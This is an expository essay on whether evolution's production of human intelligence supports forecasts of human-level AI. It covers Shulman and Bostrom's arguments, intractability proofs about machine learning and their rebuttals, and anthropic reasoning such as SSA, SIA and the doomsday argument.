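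Chalmers answers some of this in the published paper. He restricts defeaters to things that stop intelligent systems from using their abilities, and he notes that counting every possible obstacle would make the conclusion nearly trivial. The evolutionary argument is also a positive reason to accept his first premise, that there will be AI. Pigliucci's remark about the lack of progress was fair in 2009, but it is hard to repeat now that language models win gold medals at olympiads. His point that we don't know the causes of intelligence holds up better. A defender can reply that evolution produced intelligence without any such knowledge, but this only supports the claim that engineers can succeed and doesn't help predict when they will.

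### Two versions of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom point out that Moravec and Chalmers leave open how engineers would proceed. Engineers might copy evolution's method by breeding programs inside a computer. Or they might use some quite different method, in which case evolution's success matters only as a sign that the problem is not too hard. Shulman and Bostrom write out a separate argument for each case. The one they call the argument from problem difficulty runs roughly as follows:

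1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is not hard for evolutionary processes.
3. If it is not hard for evolutionary processes, then producing human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.
5. So engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before too long.

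"Not hard" here means that a fairly smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, so that evolution would usually follow it on a planet with life. The argument depends on the claim that it is not too difficult to search through all possible algorithms for one that gives human-level intelligence on affordable hardware.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms has the same first two premises. Its next premise is that we will soon have computers fast enough to repeat, within a human timescale, all the selection that produced us. They would run a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each one, copies the best with random changes, and repeats the process. The conclusion is that genetic algorithms on such computers will produce results comparable to some of evolution's, including human-level intelligence.

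Both arguments need the premise that intelligence was not hard to evolve. Testing it means asking whether our own existence could hide how unlikely human intelligence was, and what the history of life shows about how hard each step was. To test the premise about fast computers, we have to ask how much computing it would take to repeat evolution. Shulman and Bostrom think that repeating it in a straightforward way is far out of reach. Since they cannot estimate how much shortcuts would save, they say that a supporter has to rely instead on the argument from problem difficulty.

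Shulman and Bostrom are willing to grant that engineers will soon do whatever is not extremely difficult for them, assuming that somebody pays for the work and nobody prevents it. Forecasters now expect human-level machine intelligence sooner than they once did. Sarma and colleagues report that by early 2026 the central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing trends were in the 2030s, well before the 2047 median in the survey of researchers. Shulman and Bostrom say the remaining step, from what evolution did to what engineers can do, needs careful scrutiny.

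### What engineers have that evolution lacked

Turing compared engineering with evolution in the last part of his 1950 paper. He proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult mind directly. He hoped that a child's brain was something like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that it would be fairly easy to imitate. He did not expect anyone to find a good child machine at the first attempt, so the experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, and try another.

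Turing noticed that developing a child machine resembles evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement corresponds to natural selection. He expected the experimenter to be faster than evolution, because survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage and an experimenter does not have to rely on random mutations. An experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to correct it.

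Engineers often cannot trace the cause of a weakness in a large neural network, but the calculus used in training partly makes up for this. In a network with 100 billion weights, testing each weight by changing it and running the network again would take 100 billion runs. The usual training method instead works backwards through the network from the error and calculates how a small change to each weight would affect it, using roughly three times the computation of a single run in total. Natural selection has no comparable method, because an animal that dies young leaves no record of which gene caused its death. However, the training method shows only which small steps reduce the error, and someone must first choose an error worth reducing.

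Engineers have an advantage because they can choose to aim for intelligence, while natural selection often favours something else. Shulman and Bostrom note that a bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and that these drawbacks can outweigh the benefits of cleverer behaviour. In a very dangerous environment, an animal may die before it benefits from its ability to learn. When selection for intelligence is weak, each useful innovation spreads slowly, and so do any later ones that depend on it.

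They list several other inefficiencies in evolution. Much of selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune defences against parasites that keep evolving. Mutations that have always been lethal keep appearing. Some mutations have statistically similar effects, but natural selection doesn't use the results of one to predict those of another. A population can also get stuck on a design that is better than all similar designs but much worse than a very different one. An engineer could notice this and make the search explore more widely, or set a series of intelligence tests that gradually get harder. An engineer can also plug a computer into the wall, whereas evolution had to produce the chemistry that cells use to obtain energy before it could produce brains.

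Shulman and Bostrom offer most of this list in support of the argument from evolutionary algorithms. It shows that people who bred programs could avoid much of nature's waste, but it is weaker evidence that they could find intelligence by some other method. Evolution also had the advantage of working on enormous numbers of organisms at once, over billions of years, in a fully realistic world that it didn't have to simulate. Simulating an equally realistic world would take vastly more computing power than simulating a simple one. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that such realism would be necessary, because an artificial environment that rewarded abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of the one our ancestors lived in.

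They also warn that confidence in engineers' abilities must rest on evidence other than the evolutionary argument. Someone who is confident enough doesn't need that argument, because sufficiently clever engineers would probably solve even problems that are extremely difficult for blind evolution.

A little algebra shows why. Let h be the probability that intelligence was not hard to evolve. Let p be the chance that engineers succeed this century if it was not hard, and q their chance if it was. Their overall chance is then

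hp + (1 − h)q.

Suppose that a discovery about the history of life raises h from 0.5 to 0.9. For someone who thinks p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, the engineers' chance of success rises from 50 to 74 per cent. For an enthusiast who thinks p is 0.95 and q is 0.9, it rises only from 92.5 to 94.5 per cent. It also changes little for a pessimist who thinks both p and q are close to zero. The evolutionary argument matters most to people who believe that engineers can succeed if evolution had an easy path, but probably not if it needed extraordinary luck.

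### Birds and aeroplanes

Flight is the favourite example of engineers achieving what evolution already had, but people have also used the evolution of flight to argue for pessimism. In October 1903, about ten weeks before the Wright brothers flew, the *New York Times* published an editorial called "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly". Samuel Langley's flying machine had just fallen into the Potomac River. The editorial argued that because birds had needed thousands of years to evolve wings, mathematicians and mechanics might need one million to ten million years to produce a machine that really flew.

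The newspaper based its estimate of how long engineers would need on how long evolution took, but engineers can try a new wing without waiting for a generation of birds to grow up. The Wright brothers tested about 200 model wings in a small wind tunnel in late 1901. They took some ideas from nature. Wilbur had watched buzzards twist the tips of their wings to regain their balance, and the brothers built an aeroplane whose wings could twist. But they did not copy the flapping. George Cayley had suggested a century earlier that a fixed wing could hold a machine up while something else pushed it forward, and by 1903 a light petrol engine could do that.

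Birds had always shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but people did not have good measurements of lift, or engines with enough power for their weight, until around 1900. An existence proof can give engineers reason to try, but when they succeed depends on when the necessary knowledge and technology become available.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used the comparison in a 2021 essay, *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, to attack a common argument against expecting human-level machines soon. The argument is that the brain is so complex, mysterious and efficient that engineers will need a very long time to match it. Kokotajlo replies that someone in 1900 could have said the same about birds. Evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient designs that are hard to understand, even when a simpler and cruder design would do the job. The brain's complexity is therefore weak evidence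 of how hard it is to build something that performs as well. He argues that the key variables for flight were the power and weight of engines, and suggests that the size of neural networks and the length of their training may play a similar part for intelligence.

This is a good reply to anyone who infers difficulty from complexity alone, but it doesn't show that a simple design for intelligence exists. A writer in 1900 could not have known from looking at birds that there was a simple design for flight. That became clear only after somebody had built an aeroplane. Evidence that size is the key ingredient in intelligence has to come from the performance of neural networks.

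Flight and intelligence also differ in what counts as success. An aeroplane flies faster and carries more than any bird, but it cannot land on a twig, live on insects or lay eggs. It still counts as a success because people only wanted to travel through the air. Human-level machine intelligence is a much broader goal, like building a machine that can do nearly everything in the air that any bird can. The goal still covers only cognitive performance, so engineers do not need to replicate biological functions such as reproduction.

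### Things that engineers still cannot make

Engineers have not yet reproduced most of nature's products, which suggests that they can't easily make everything evolution makes easily. For example, nobody has used non-living chemicals to build a cell that can feed itself, grow and keep dividing, although bacteria do all three.

One of the closest attempts to build a living cell came from researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute. In 2010 they announced that they had made a bacterium's complete genome, about a million letters of DNA, from chemically produced pieces and put it into a cell of a related species. The cell then lived and reproduced under the new genome's control. In 2016 they reported a bacterium with only 473 genes, and they did not know what 149 of them did. In both cases the rest of the cell came from an existing bacterium.

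A self-reproducing cell is a weaker counterexample than it looks. The premise is only that engineers will not find something extremely difficult if it was *not hard* for evolution. Nobody knows whether the first cell was a likely result of the early Earth's chemistry or an extremely unlikely accident. If it was an accident, the premise does not apply to it.

A trait that evolution has produced many times would be a better test. Maize and many other plants concentrate carbon dioxide inside their leaves before using it, a process called C4 photosynthesis, which makes them more productive in hot and dry places. It has evolved independently more than 60 times, so it was not hard for evolution, at least once there were ordinary plants to start from. Rice lacks it, and in 2008 an international group of scientists began trying to add it. They had living rice plants and the genes of maize to work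 from, but had not succeeded after fifteen years. The case shows that a trait evolution can easily reach through small improvements can be hard for people to engineer, even when they have both the starting plant and a working example, though fifteen years is not long enough to show that the task is extremely difficult.

Engineers have done much better when they were free to use means other than nature's. Some bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia at ordinary temperatures and pressures. Chemists still cannot match this process, but since 1913 factories have made ammonia in enormous quantities with iron catalysts, temperatures above 400 °C and very high pressures. Aeroplanes likewise fly without feathers or muscles. Living cells and C4 rice are different because the goal includes using nature's own materials and methods.

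If we define intelligence by performance, as Shulman and Bostrom do, engineers can use any materials and any method, so successes such as ammonia are the better comparison. If the goal is an exact working copy of a brain, failures such as the cell are more relevant. The examples also show that "if evolution made it, engineers can too" is a rule of thumb with exceptions. They support moderate confidence that engineers can match an evolved ability, but not Moravec's "great confidence" that they will do it soon.

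### A proof that learning cannot succeed?

A group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists claim to have proved that one popular approach, learning from examples of human behaviour, cannot in practice produce a machine with human-like cognition (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*). They accept that thinking is a form of computation and that a thinking machine is possible in principle. But they deny that engineers can actually build one, and they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too.

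Their claim is about how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the size of its input. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of that size, such as n³ for an input of size n. When n is 100, n³ is a million. An intractable problem may need more like 2ⁿ steps, which is about 10³⁰ for the same n, so faster computers help little as n grows.

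Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, each pairing a situation s with something b that a human might do in it. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any existing or future learning method. The researchers also guarantee that a suitable algorithm exists and allow that it may run quickly, so any difficulty must lie in finding it. The algorithm must fit into a computer memory of some fixed size.

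They also set a very low standard of success. For each situation s, let B_s be the set of things a human might do in it, out of a set B of all possible behaviours. If |B_s| is the number of behaviours in the first set and |B| the number in the second, a machine that picked at random would choose a human-like behaviour with probability |B_s|/|B|. Dr Ingenia has to find an algorithm A for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n),

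where n is the length of the description of a situation, and ε(n) is a margin that may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. In other words, A need only be slightly better than chance. She does not even have to find such an algorithm every time, so long as her probability of success is not negligible either.

The proof works by contradiction. It uses an artificial puzzle in which a solver sees samples of long strings of bits, each paired with a single bit. The solver must decide whether a short, fast program predicts the single bit perfectly from the string, or no program of that length does appreciably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this puzzle is intractable, given an unproved assumption about the limits of fast computation that nearly all computer scientists believe.

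Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method for her own problem. She could treat the strings in Hirahara's puzzle as situations and the single bits as behaviours, run her method several times, and test the resulting algorithms on fresh samples. If the best one clearly beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and if none did, she could conclude that none exists. She would then have solved the puzzle quickly, which is impossible, so she has no fast method.

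Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that machines with human-like minds are astronomically unlikely to appear within the next few decades. However much such a system improves, they write, "it will be off by light-years, wrong in exponentially many situations". They call existing systems decoys that look human only when the tests are not rigorous enough. They also argue that engineers cannot avoid this difficulty by modelling language, reasoning and perception separately and then joining the parts, because a fast way to do that would also be a fast way to model the whole mind.

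### How did evolution manage it?

If the problem is so hard, how did human minds come to exist at all? The main text of the article doesn't address this question directly. It comes closest when it distinguishes what is possible in principle from what is feasible in practice. Fodor's example of flying pigs doesn't help answer the question, because there are eight billion human minds and no one has ever seen a flying pig.

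The existence of people does not contradict the theorem, because evolution never faced Dr Ingenia's problem. She has to match a pattern of behaviour that existed before she started, whereas evolution had no behaviour to match and did not have to produce human beings in particular. But this also makes the theorem less relevant to the evolutionary argument, because an engineer who wants human-level performance need not match human behaviour either. A machine that proves theorems and diagnoses illnesses as well as we do would count as human-level even if it did so in a way no human would.

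Children are harder to reconcile with the theorem. They come to behave like other people after a modest amount of experience, with help from the brains they inherit. The theorem covers every possible learning method, so if it applied to actual human behaviour, it would apply to whatever method children use.

### Structure in human behaviour

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the proof is flawed because the meaning of D changes. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof allows D to be any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. Hirahara's puzzle is hard because it includes some very peculiar distributions, and nobody has shown that human behaviour is one of them. The proof establishes only that no method can learn *everything* a fast program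 could do, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

Human behaviour is full of structure. Someone predicting a chess player's next move, for example, can ignore every illegal move. Photographs also contain regular patterns of edges and surfaces. A learning method whose built-in preferences, or "inductive biases", suit such patterns may succeed where a method that must handle every possible pattern would fail. This would also explain how children learn, if evolution gave them brains whose biases suit the world they are born into.

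Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the proof with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, to show that the proof contains an error. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no machine can feasibly learn to label these photographs, yet neural networks have done so successfully since 2012. He notes that the same reasoning would also "prove" that a machine cannot learn to tell dark pictures from light ones, which is a trivial task.

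He compares the mistake to a familiar one about logic puzzles. As far as anyone knows, the general problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together is intractable. But if each condition involves only two variables, a computer can solve it quickly. The general difficulty of a problem therefore does not show that a particular case is hard.

Iris van Rooij has stressed that the proof allows only distributions that a computer can sample quickly. Guerzhoy answers that these still include much that no human would ever do, such as "behaviour" produced by a cryptographic function, which engineers design so that nobody can work backwards from its outputs.

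Guerzhoy doubts that the proof can be repaired by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including cryptographic ones, and that human behaviour therefore contains parts no machine could learn. People need pen and paper for long calculations, and if the data include their working, the learning problem may become easy. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, the problem becomes impossible but also uninteresting. He does not claim to have proved the opposite of the theorem. Human behaviour might still be intractable to learn, but showing this would require facts about human behaviour.

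He also rejects the claim that Dr Ingenia's ideal conditions make her problem easier than the real one. They help in some ways, but having to cope with any distribution may make her problem much harder.

Language models provide some evidence too. Van Rooij and colleagues say that their result applies to language alone, and their standard for success is only slightly better than chance. Even after many pages of text, a model choosing the next word from a vocabulary of 100,000 does far better than chance at picking one that a person might have written. The theorem is about what happens as situations grow longer without limit, so no success at a fixed length contradicts it. For the same reason, it cannot show that machines must fail at the limited lengths people deal with.

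The distribution of tasks matters just as much to people who claim success. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves a short theorem about an agent A that faces a finite list of tasks τ₁, …, τₘ. Write Π(τ, A) for its performance on task τ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and G_μ(A) for its average performance when the tasks come up with frequencies μ. Then

inf_μ G_μ(A) = min_j Π(τⱼ, A).

The left side is the agent's average score under the least favourable mixture of tasks, and the right side is its score on its worst task. They are equal because the least favourable mixture contains only that task. A machine that scores 0.95 on nine tasks and 0.1 on a tenth therefore has a guaranteed average of only 0.1. The paper concludes that nobody can coherently call a system generally intelligent for exceeding some average score without specifying the tasks and their proportions. A person who scored 0.95 on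 the first nine tasks but had never learned the tenth would also fail a test over all mixtures.

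## Could our own existence hide how unlikely human intelligence was?

Both versions of the evolutionary argument need the premise that intelligence was not hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom object to supporting this premise with the fact that evolution produced intelligence on the one planet whose history we know, because we could cite that fact no matter how unlikely the result was.

They compare two scenarios. In the first, Non-hard Intelligence, simple algorithms for intelligence are plentiful, evolution can reach them by small improvements, and most planets with life also develop human-level intelligence. In the second, Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms are rare, no smooth path leads to human-level intelligence, and only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life develops it. In both scenarios, every civilisation that looks into its own past will find that evolution produced it, because planets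 where evolution failed to produce intelligence have nobody to observe the failure.

This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only those who exist can observe the evidence. If a researcher interviews skydivers about their last jump, she will find that nearly all of their parachutes opened, even if parachutes often fail, because she can't interview those who died.

The effect weakens only the inference that, because evolution produced human intelligence, producing it was not hard. It doesn't weaken the claim that intelligent machines are possible, because even one lucky success shows that intelligence can be produced.

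Most other products of evolution do not have this problem. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman imagines a naive engineer who sees that both sonar and intelligence evolved on Earth and guesses that they are about equally difficult. Her reasoning is sensible for sonar, because if sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would probably live on a planet without it. But we could not have found ourselves on a planet where intelligence never evolved.

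Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, accepts that our existence counts against any hypothesis on which there would probably be no observers at all. The visible universe contains very roughly 10²⁴ planets. If there were nothing beyond it, and intelligence arose on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the chance of even one civilisation anywhere would be at most about 10⁻⁹⁷⁶. Such an extreme version of Hard Intelligence is therefore believable only if the universe is infinite or vastly larger than what we can see. Cosmologists take both possibilities seriously. A less extreme version, in which one planet in 10²⁰ produces intelligence, doesn't need a larger universe, because we would expect about 10,000 civilisations in the visible universe alone.

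### Ten rooms or a thousand

Philosophers disagree about what else we can learn from the fact that we exist. Shulman and Bostrom introduce the two leading views with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, each in a separate room. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand. The rooms are numbered from 1, and nobody can see or talk to anyone else. God explains the arrangement to everyone, and then you learn that your room number is 10 or lower. What probability should you give to heads?

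The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is the rule that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all observers in your reference class. The reference class is the group of observers you count yourself among, which here is everyone God created. Before you learn your room number, SSA leaves heads at 1/2, because everyone is in your situation whichever way the coin fell. After heads, a random person is certain to be in one of the first ten rooms, but after tails the chance is only 10 in 1,000. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of heads rises to

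(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/100) = 100/101,

or about 99 per cent.

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Before you learn your room number, you should think tails 100 times as likely as heads, because a thousand people would be in your situation after tails and only ten after heads. When you learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, heads and tails become equally likely again, because those rooms hold ten people either way.

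| | Probability of heads before you learn your room | Probability of heads afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SSA with SIA added | 1/101 | 1/2 |

We can write both rules as formulas. For each possible world w, let P(w) be its probability before you take your own existence into account. Let n(w) be the number of observers in w whose evidence is exactly like yours, and r(w) the number in your reference class. Under SSA alone, the new probability of w is proportional to

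P(w) × n(w)/r(w).

SIA multiplies this by r(w), because a world with more observers gets a higher probability. The two r(w) terms cancel, leaving

P(w) × n(w).

For this reason, people who accept SIA do not have to decide who belongs in the reference class, provided that it includes everyone whose evidence is exactly like theirs. (They usually call the combination simply SIA.)

The two camps disagree about whether you learn anything from the fact that you exist. Shulman illustrates the case for SIA with a radio show that tosses a coin, then calls one random phone number if the coin lands heads or 100 if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you should think tails much more likely than heads. Supporters of SIA treat your existence as the same kind of evidence.

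The comparison is imperfect, because people who don't get a call still exist and can notice that no call came. Bostrom illustrates the same difficulty with a messenger who picks someone at random from all *possible* observers and then checks whether that person exists. If the messenger finds the person, this is evidence for a world with many people, because he might have found no one, whereas you could never have discovered that you did not exist. Bostrom concludes that you should treat yourself as a sample from the observers who actually exist, not from all those who might have existed.

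### What the coin implies about evolution

Suppose that the reference class contains only evolved beings of human-level intelligence. Whether intelligence is hard or easy to evolve, every member of that class comes from a planet where it evolved. As long as the universe is large enough to contain some such beings in both scenarios, SSA leaves the probabilities of Hard and Non-hard Intelligence unchanged.

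We can still use SSA to learn about traits that we did not need. Shulman and Bostrom compare two hypotheses that seem equally likely at first: echolocation exists on 1 per cent of planets with observers like us, or on all of them. We find it on Earth. A random observer would have a 1 per cent chance of finding it under the first hypothesis and would be certain to find it under the second, so the second becomes 100 times as likely as the first. The calculation is the same as for the coin, with echolocation in place of a low room number.

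But anything our evolution required could have been extraordinarily improbable, and we couldn't tell from the fact that it happened. Shulman and Bostrom's list of such requirements includes the origin of life, complex cells, nervous systems, the layout of the Solar System and even the laws of physics. Someone who relies on SSA must therefore look for other evidence, such as the dates of evolutionary events and abilities that evolved outside our ancestry.

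SIA gives a very different result. In a universe of a given size, Non-hard Intelligence implies about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us as Hard Intelligence does, so SIA multiplies the odds in its favour by 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Hardly any evidence could reverse this. If biologists found evidence that favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to 1, the odds would still favour Non-hard Intelligence by 10⁹⁷⁶ to 1. Shulman and Bostrom say that someone who accepts SIA should then still be happy to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard to evolve. In his slides, Shulman calls this "almost an a priori argument", meaning one that needs almost no observation.

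### Late arrivals in a quiet sky

SIA nearly rules out the hypothesis that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve, but it doesn't simply favour the hypothesis that makes it easiest. It favours hypotheses on which more observers have *our* evidence, including the fact that humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, there would be more civilisations, but fewer of them would have appeared as late as ours. This favours an intermediate difficulty, at which intelligence usually takes several billion years to evolve and appears on many, but not all, planets with life.

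We also see no sign of aliens. If intelligent life were common and could travel between the stars, some of it might have colonised the Earth before humans could evolve, and nobody here would observe an empty sky. Something must prevent this, and researchers call the combined obstacles the Great Filter. One explanation is that intelligence is rare. Another is that civilisations are common but either can't cross interstellar space or destroy themselves first. SIA favours the second explanation because it allows many more observers in our position. According to Shulman and Bostrom, someone who initially gave explanations of this kind only a 0.1 per cent chance would end up preferring them to the claim that advanced life is extremely rare.

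The self-indication assumption (SIA) can support the claim that intelligence evolves easily and also count against the most powerful artificial intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom cite an argument by the researcher Katja Grace that machine intelligence would probably be good at overcoming the obstacles to interstellar travel. If SIA favours a universe in which many civilisations arise but none spreads to other stars, it also counts against machines powerful enough to do so.

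Shulman and Bostrom think this argument may be irrelevant because of another implication of SIA, which comes from Bostrom's simulation argument. If computer simulations of brains can be conscious, an advanced civilisation could run enormous numbers of simulated people with our experiences, and they might greatly outnumber the unsimulated people who have them. Someone who accepts SIA and gives this even a small chance should become extremely confident of being in a simulation. The empty sky would then not be reliable evidence about the galaxy outside the simulation.

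For simulations to be this common, intelligence has to evolve often enough for advanced civilisations to claim much of the matter and energy suitable for computing. After that, additional civilisations add few observers like us. Under SIA, intelligence could therefore be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not so rare that most of those resources go unused. The simulation hypothesis also makes it more likely that artificial intelligence is feasible, because advanced AI would make large simulated populations easier to produce.

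### The presumptuous philosopher

In Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA, physicists in the year 2100 have narrowed their search for a theory of everything to two candidates. T₁ implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and T₂ implies that it contains a trillion times as many. The existing evidence favours neither theory, and the physicists are preparing a simple experiment that will refute one of them. A philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary because T₂ is already about a trillion times more likely to be true than T₁.

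Bostrom finds it absurd that anyone could settle a question in physics by counting the observers that each theory implies. He adds that SIA would make us certain that the universe is infinite if we initially gave that any chance, even though whether it is infinite seems to be an open scientific question.

The philosopher's reasoning is the same as the SIA argument that intelligence is easy to evolve. A person could reach that conclusion without examining any fossils. If we reject the reasoning in physics, we need a good reason to accept it in biology.

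In *SIA > SSA, part 4*, Carlsmith (2021) defends SIA by arguing that its rivals have worse consequences. He calls the case a candidate for a "good bullet", a conclusion that is unpleasant to accept but lets us keep a simple theory and avoid many other problems. He says only that we shouldn't rule SIA out because of this conclusion, not that we should definitely accept it.

Part of his defence relies on a puzzle called Sleeping Beauty. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after erasing her memory of Monday. When she wakes, what probability should she give to the coin having landed heads? SIA gives 1/3, and SSA gives 1/2 if the reference class is her possible awakenings.

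Now suppose the researchers wake her on both days whatever the coin does. There are four equally likely possibilities: heads and Monday, heads and Tuesday, tails and Monday, tails and Tuesday. If someone then tells her it is not heads and Tuesday, three remain, and the probability of heads is 1/3. Carlsmith finds this a compelling reason to answer 1/3 in the original puzzle too. But if tails led to a trillion awakenings, the same reasoning would make Beauty almost certain of tails, just as the presumptuous philosopher is almost certain of T₂. Anyone who accepts the reasoning for two awakenings has to explain why it fails for a trillion.

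A defender of SSA can answer that the two versions of the experiment differ. In one, Beauty rules out an awakening that could have happened, while in the other she would never have been woken on Tuesday after heads. Whether this difference matters is much the same question as whether we learn anything from the fact that we exist, so the puzzle is unlikely to persuade someone who already thinks we don't.

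Carlsmith's objection that SSA is presumptuous too is harder to answer. The best-known example is the doomsday argument. Suppose humanity will either die out after 200 billion people have lived or survive until there have been 200 trillion, and you are among the first 200 billion. If you are a random human, being this early is 1,000 times as likely if humanity dies out soon. Someone who had put the chance of early extinction at 5 per cent should therefore raise it to about 98 per cent, without learning anything about wars or diseases. SIA exactly cancels this change, because it also multiplies the odds of the larger population by 1,000.

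Carlsmith also describes a case in which SSA seems to give people magical powers. In it, you are the only person in the world, and a boulder is rolling towards a puppy. You firmly intend to press a button that will create a trillion more people unless the boulder swerves. If it doesn't swerve, you will be the first of about a trillion people, which would be very improbable for a random member of the class. Even if the ordinary laws of motion give a one in a million chance of a swerve, SSA implies odds of about a million to one in favour of it. This seems worse than being overconfident about cosmology, since intending to press a button has no effect on a boulder.

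*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* makes the stronger claim that anyone who rejects SIA must accept the doomsday argument and some even stranger conclusions. Bostrom rejects SIA but thinks he can avoid the doomsday argument by being more flexible about the reference class.

### Who belongs in the reference class?

SSA gives no answer without a reference class, and different classes can give very different answers. In the coin example, Shulman and Bostrom note that if the class includes only people who have discovered that they are in one of the first ten rooms, SSA leaves the probability of heads at 1/2. Everyone in that class has made the same discovery, so it can't favor heads or tails.

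The choice of reference class matters just as much for evolution. Our existence was uninformative under SSA because the reference class contained only beings of human-level intelligence. Suppose instead that it included every animal that has experiences. If most planets with life develop human-level intelligence, some small share of all animals will be people. If only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does so, and animals are about as numerous on each planet, that share will be roughly 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times smaller. Finding that you are a person rather than a mouse would then favour Non-hard Intelligence about as strongly as SIA does. The claim that we learn nothing from our own existence therefore depends on excluding less intelligent animals from the reference class.

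Bostrom argues that the class must not be so wide that it includes rocks, or so narrow that it excludes everyone born before you. Within those limits, the choice of class can still matter. He imagines someone who is sure that the people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA will die out exactly when the human species does. The doomsday argument gives one probability of extinction by 2100 if she counts herself among all humans, and another if she counts herself only among the people who know this fact. Both probabilities are for the same event, so at least one must be wrong. Adjusting her starting probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because the two classes give different answers whatever probabilities she starts with.

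He replies that choosing a reference class is partly subjective, and that the same thinker may use different classes at different times. This is less damaging than it sounds, because people also start with different prior probabilities, and strong evidence can still bring them to similar conclusions. But the reply works only when the evidence is strong on every reasonable choice of class. For our own existence, one choice leaves the probabilities unchanged and another changes them by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. There is also no obvious fact about the world that would make one class correct, and Carlsmith counts this indeterminacy among his main reasons for preferring SIA.

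Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, avoids both reference classes and SIA by updating on the fact that *someone* exists with exactly your memories and perceptions. If each observer has a tiny chance of having them, a universe with twice as many observers is about twice as likely to contain such a person. In a universe of moderate size, this gives much the same results as SIA. But if the universe is so large that somebody with your exact memories is almost certain to exist even when intelligence is hard to evolve, your existence is no evidence about how hard it is. Hard Intelligence needs an enormous universe anyway, so this method does not rule it out.

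SIA has problems too. Carlsmith admits that it makes people certain they live in an infinite world, yet provides no clear way to compare infinite worlds. An infinite universe would contain infinitely many observers like us whether intelligence arose on most planets or on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. SIA therefore favors Non-hard Intelligence enormously only if we add a rule for comparing infinite populations, such as counting observers per unit of volume. Carlsmith replies that several other attractive theories in ethics and decision-making also break down with infinities, and philosophers still use them. He prefers SIA to SSA but remains open to a better theory than either.

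### From humans to machines

These assumptions affect the forecast for machines by changing the probability that intelligence was not hard to evolve. The person in the earlier example gives engineers an 80 per cent chance of success this century if it was not hard and a 20 per cent chance if it was, and she starts by treating the two possibilities as equally likely. If she accepts SSA and counts only evolved intelligent beings, human existence leaves her forecast at 50 per cent. If she accepts SIA, and the only alternative to Non-hard Intelligence is the extreme version of Hard Intelligence, her forecast rises to almost 80 per cent.

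A high estimate of how often intelligence evolves should be treated with caution. The self-indication assumption (SIA) is much more useful for ruling out extreme luck than for showing that human intelligence required little luck. Once we allow for simulations, SIA gives little reason to favour intelligence evolving on most planets with life over it evolving on one in a million, because either rate may be enough for civilisations to fill the available space. The difference could matter a great deal to engineers trying to repeat evolution, since at the lower rate they would have to expect about a million failures for every success.

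Shulman goes further in his slides, arguing that SIA favours theories on which intelligence is as easy to evolve as our evidence allows, and therefore theories on which AI is easy to design. He also warns that accepting SIA means accepting many counterintuitive results. He says that under the version of SSA that treats our planet as a random sample of planets with civilisations, the evidence changes the probabilities only moderately, and the answer depends on one's initial beliefs.

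### Would a machine be better evidence?

A machine with human-level intelligence would give us evidence without the bias that affects our own case. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved at least once, in the observers' own ancestry. We would still be here if every attempt to build such a machine had failed, so a success would be informative in the same way as the evolution of echolocation.

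Building human-level machine intelligence would be direct evidence that engineers can do it, and weaker evidence that intelligence was not hard to evolve. If the undecided person in the example saw engineers succeed this century, her odds that intelligence was not hard to evolve would rise by a factor of 80/20, or 4, taking her confidence from 50 to 80 per cent. If they tried all century and failed, it would fall to 20 per cent. Success would tell an enthusiast almost nothing about evolution if he expected engineers to succeed whether or not intelligence was hard to evolve.

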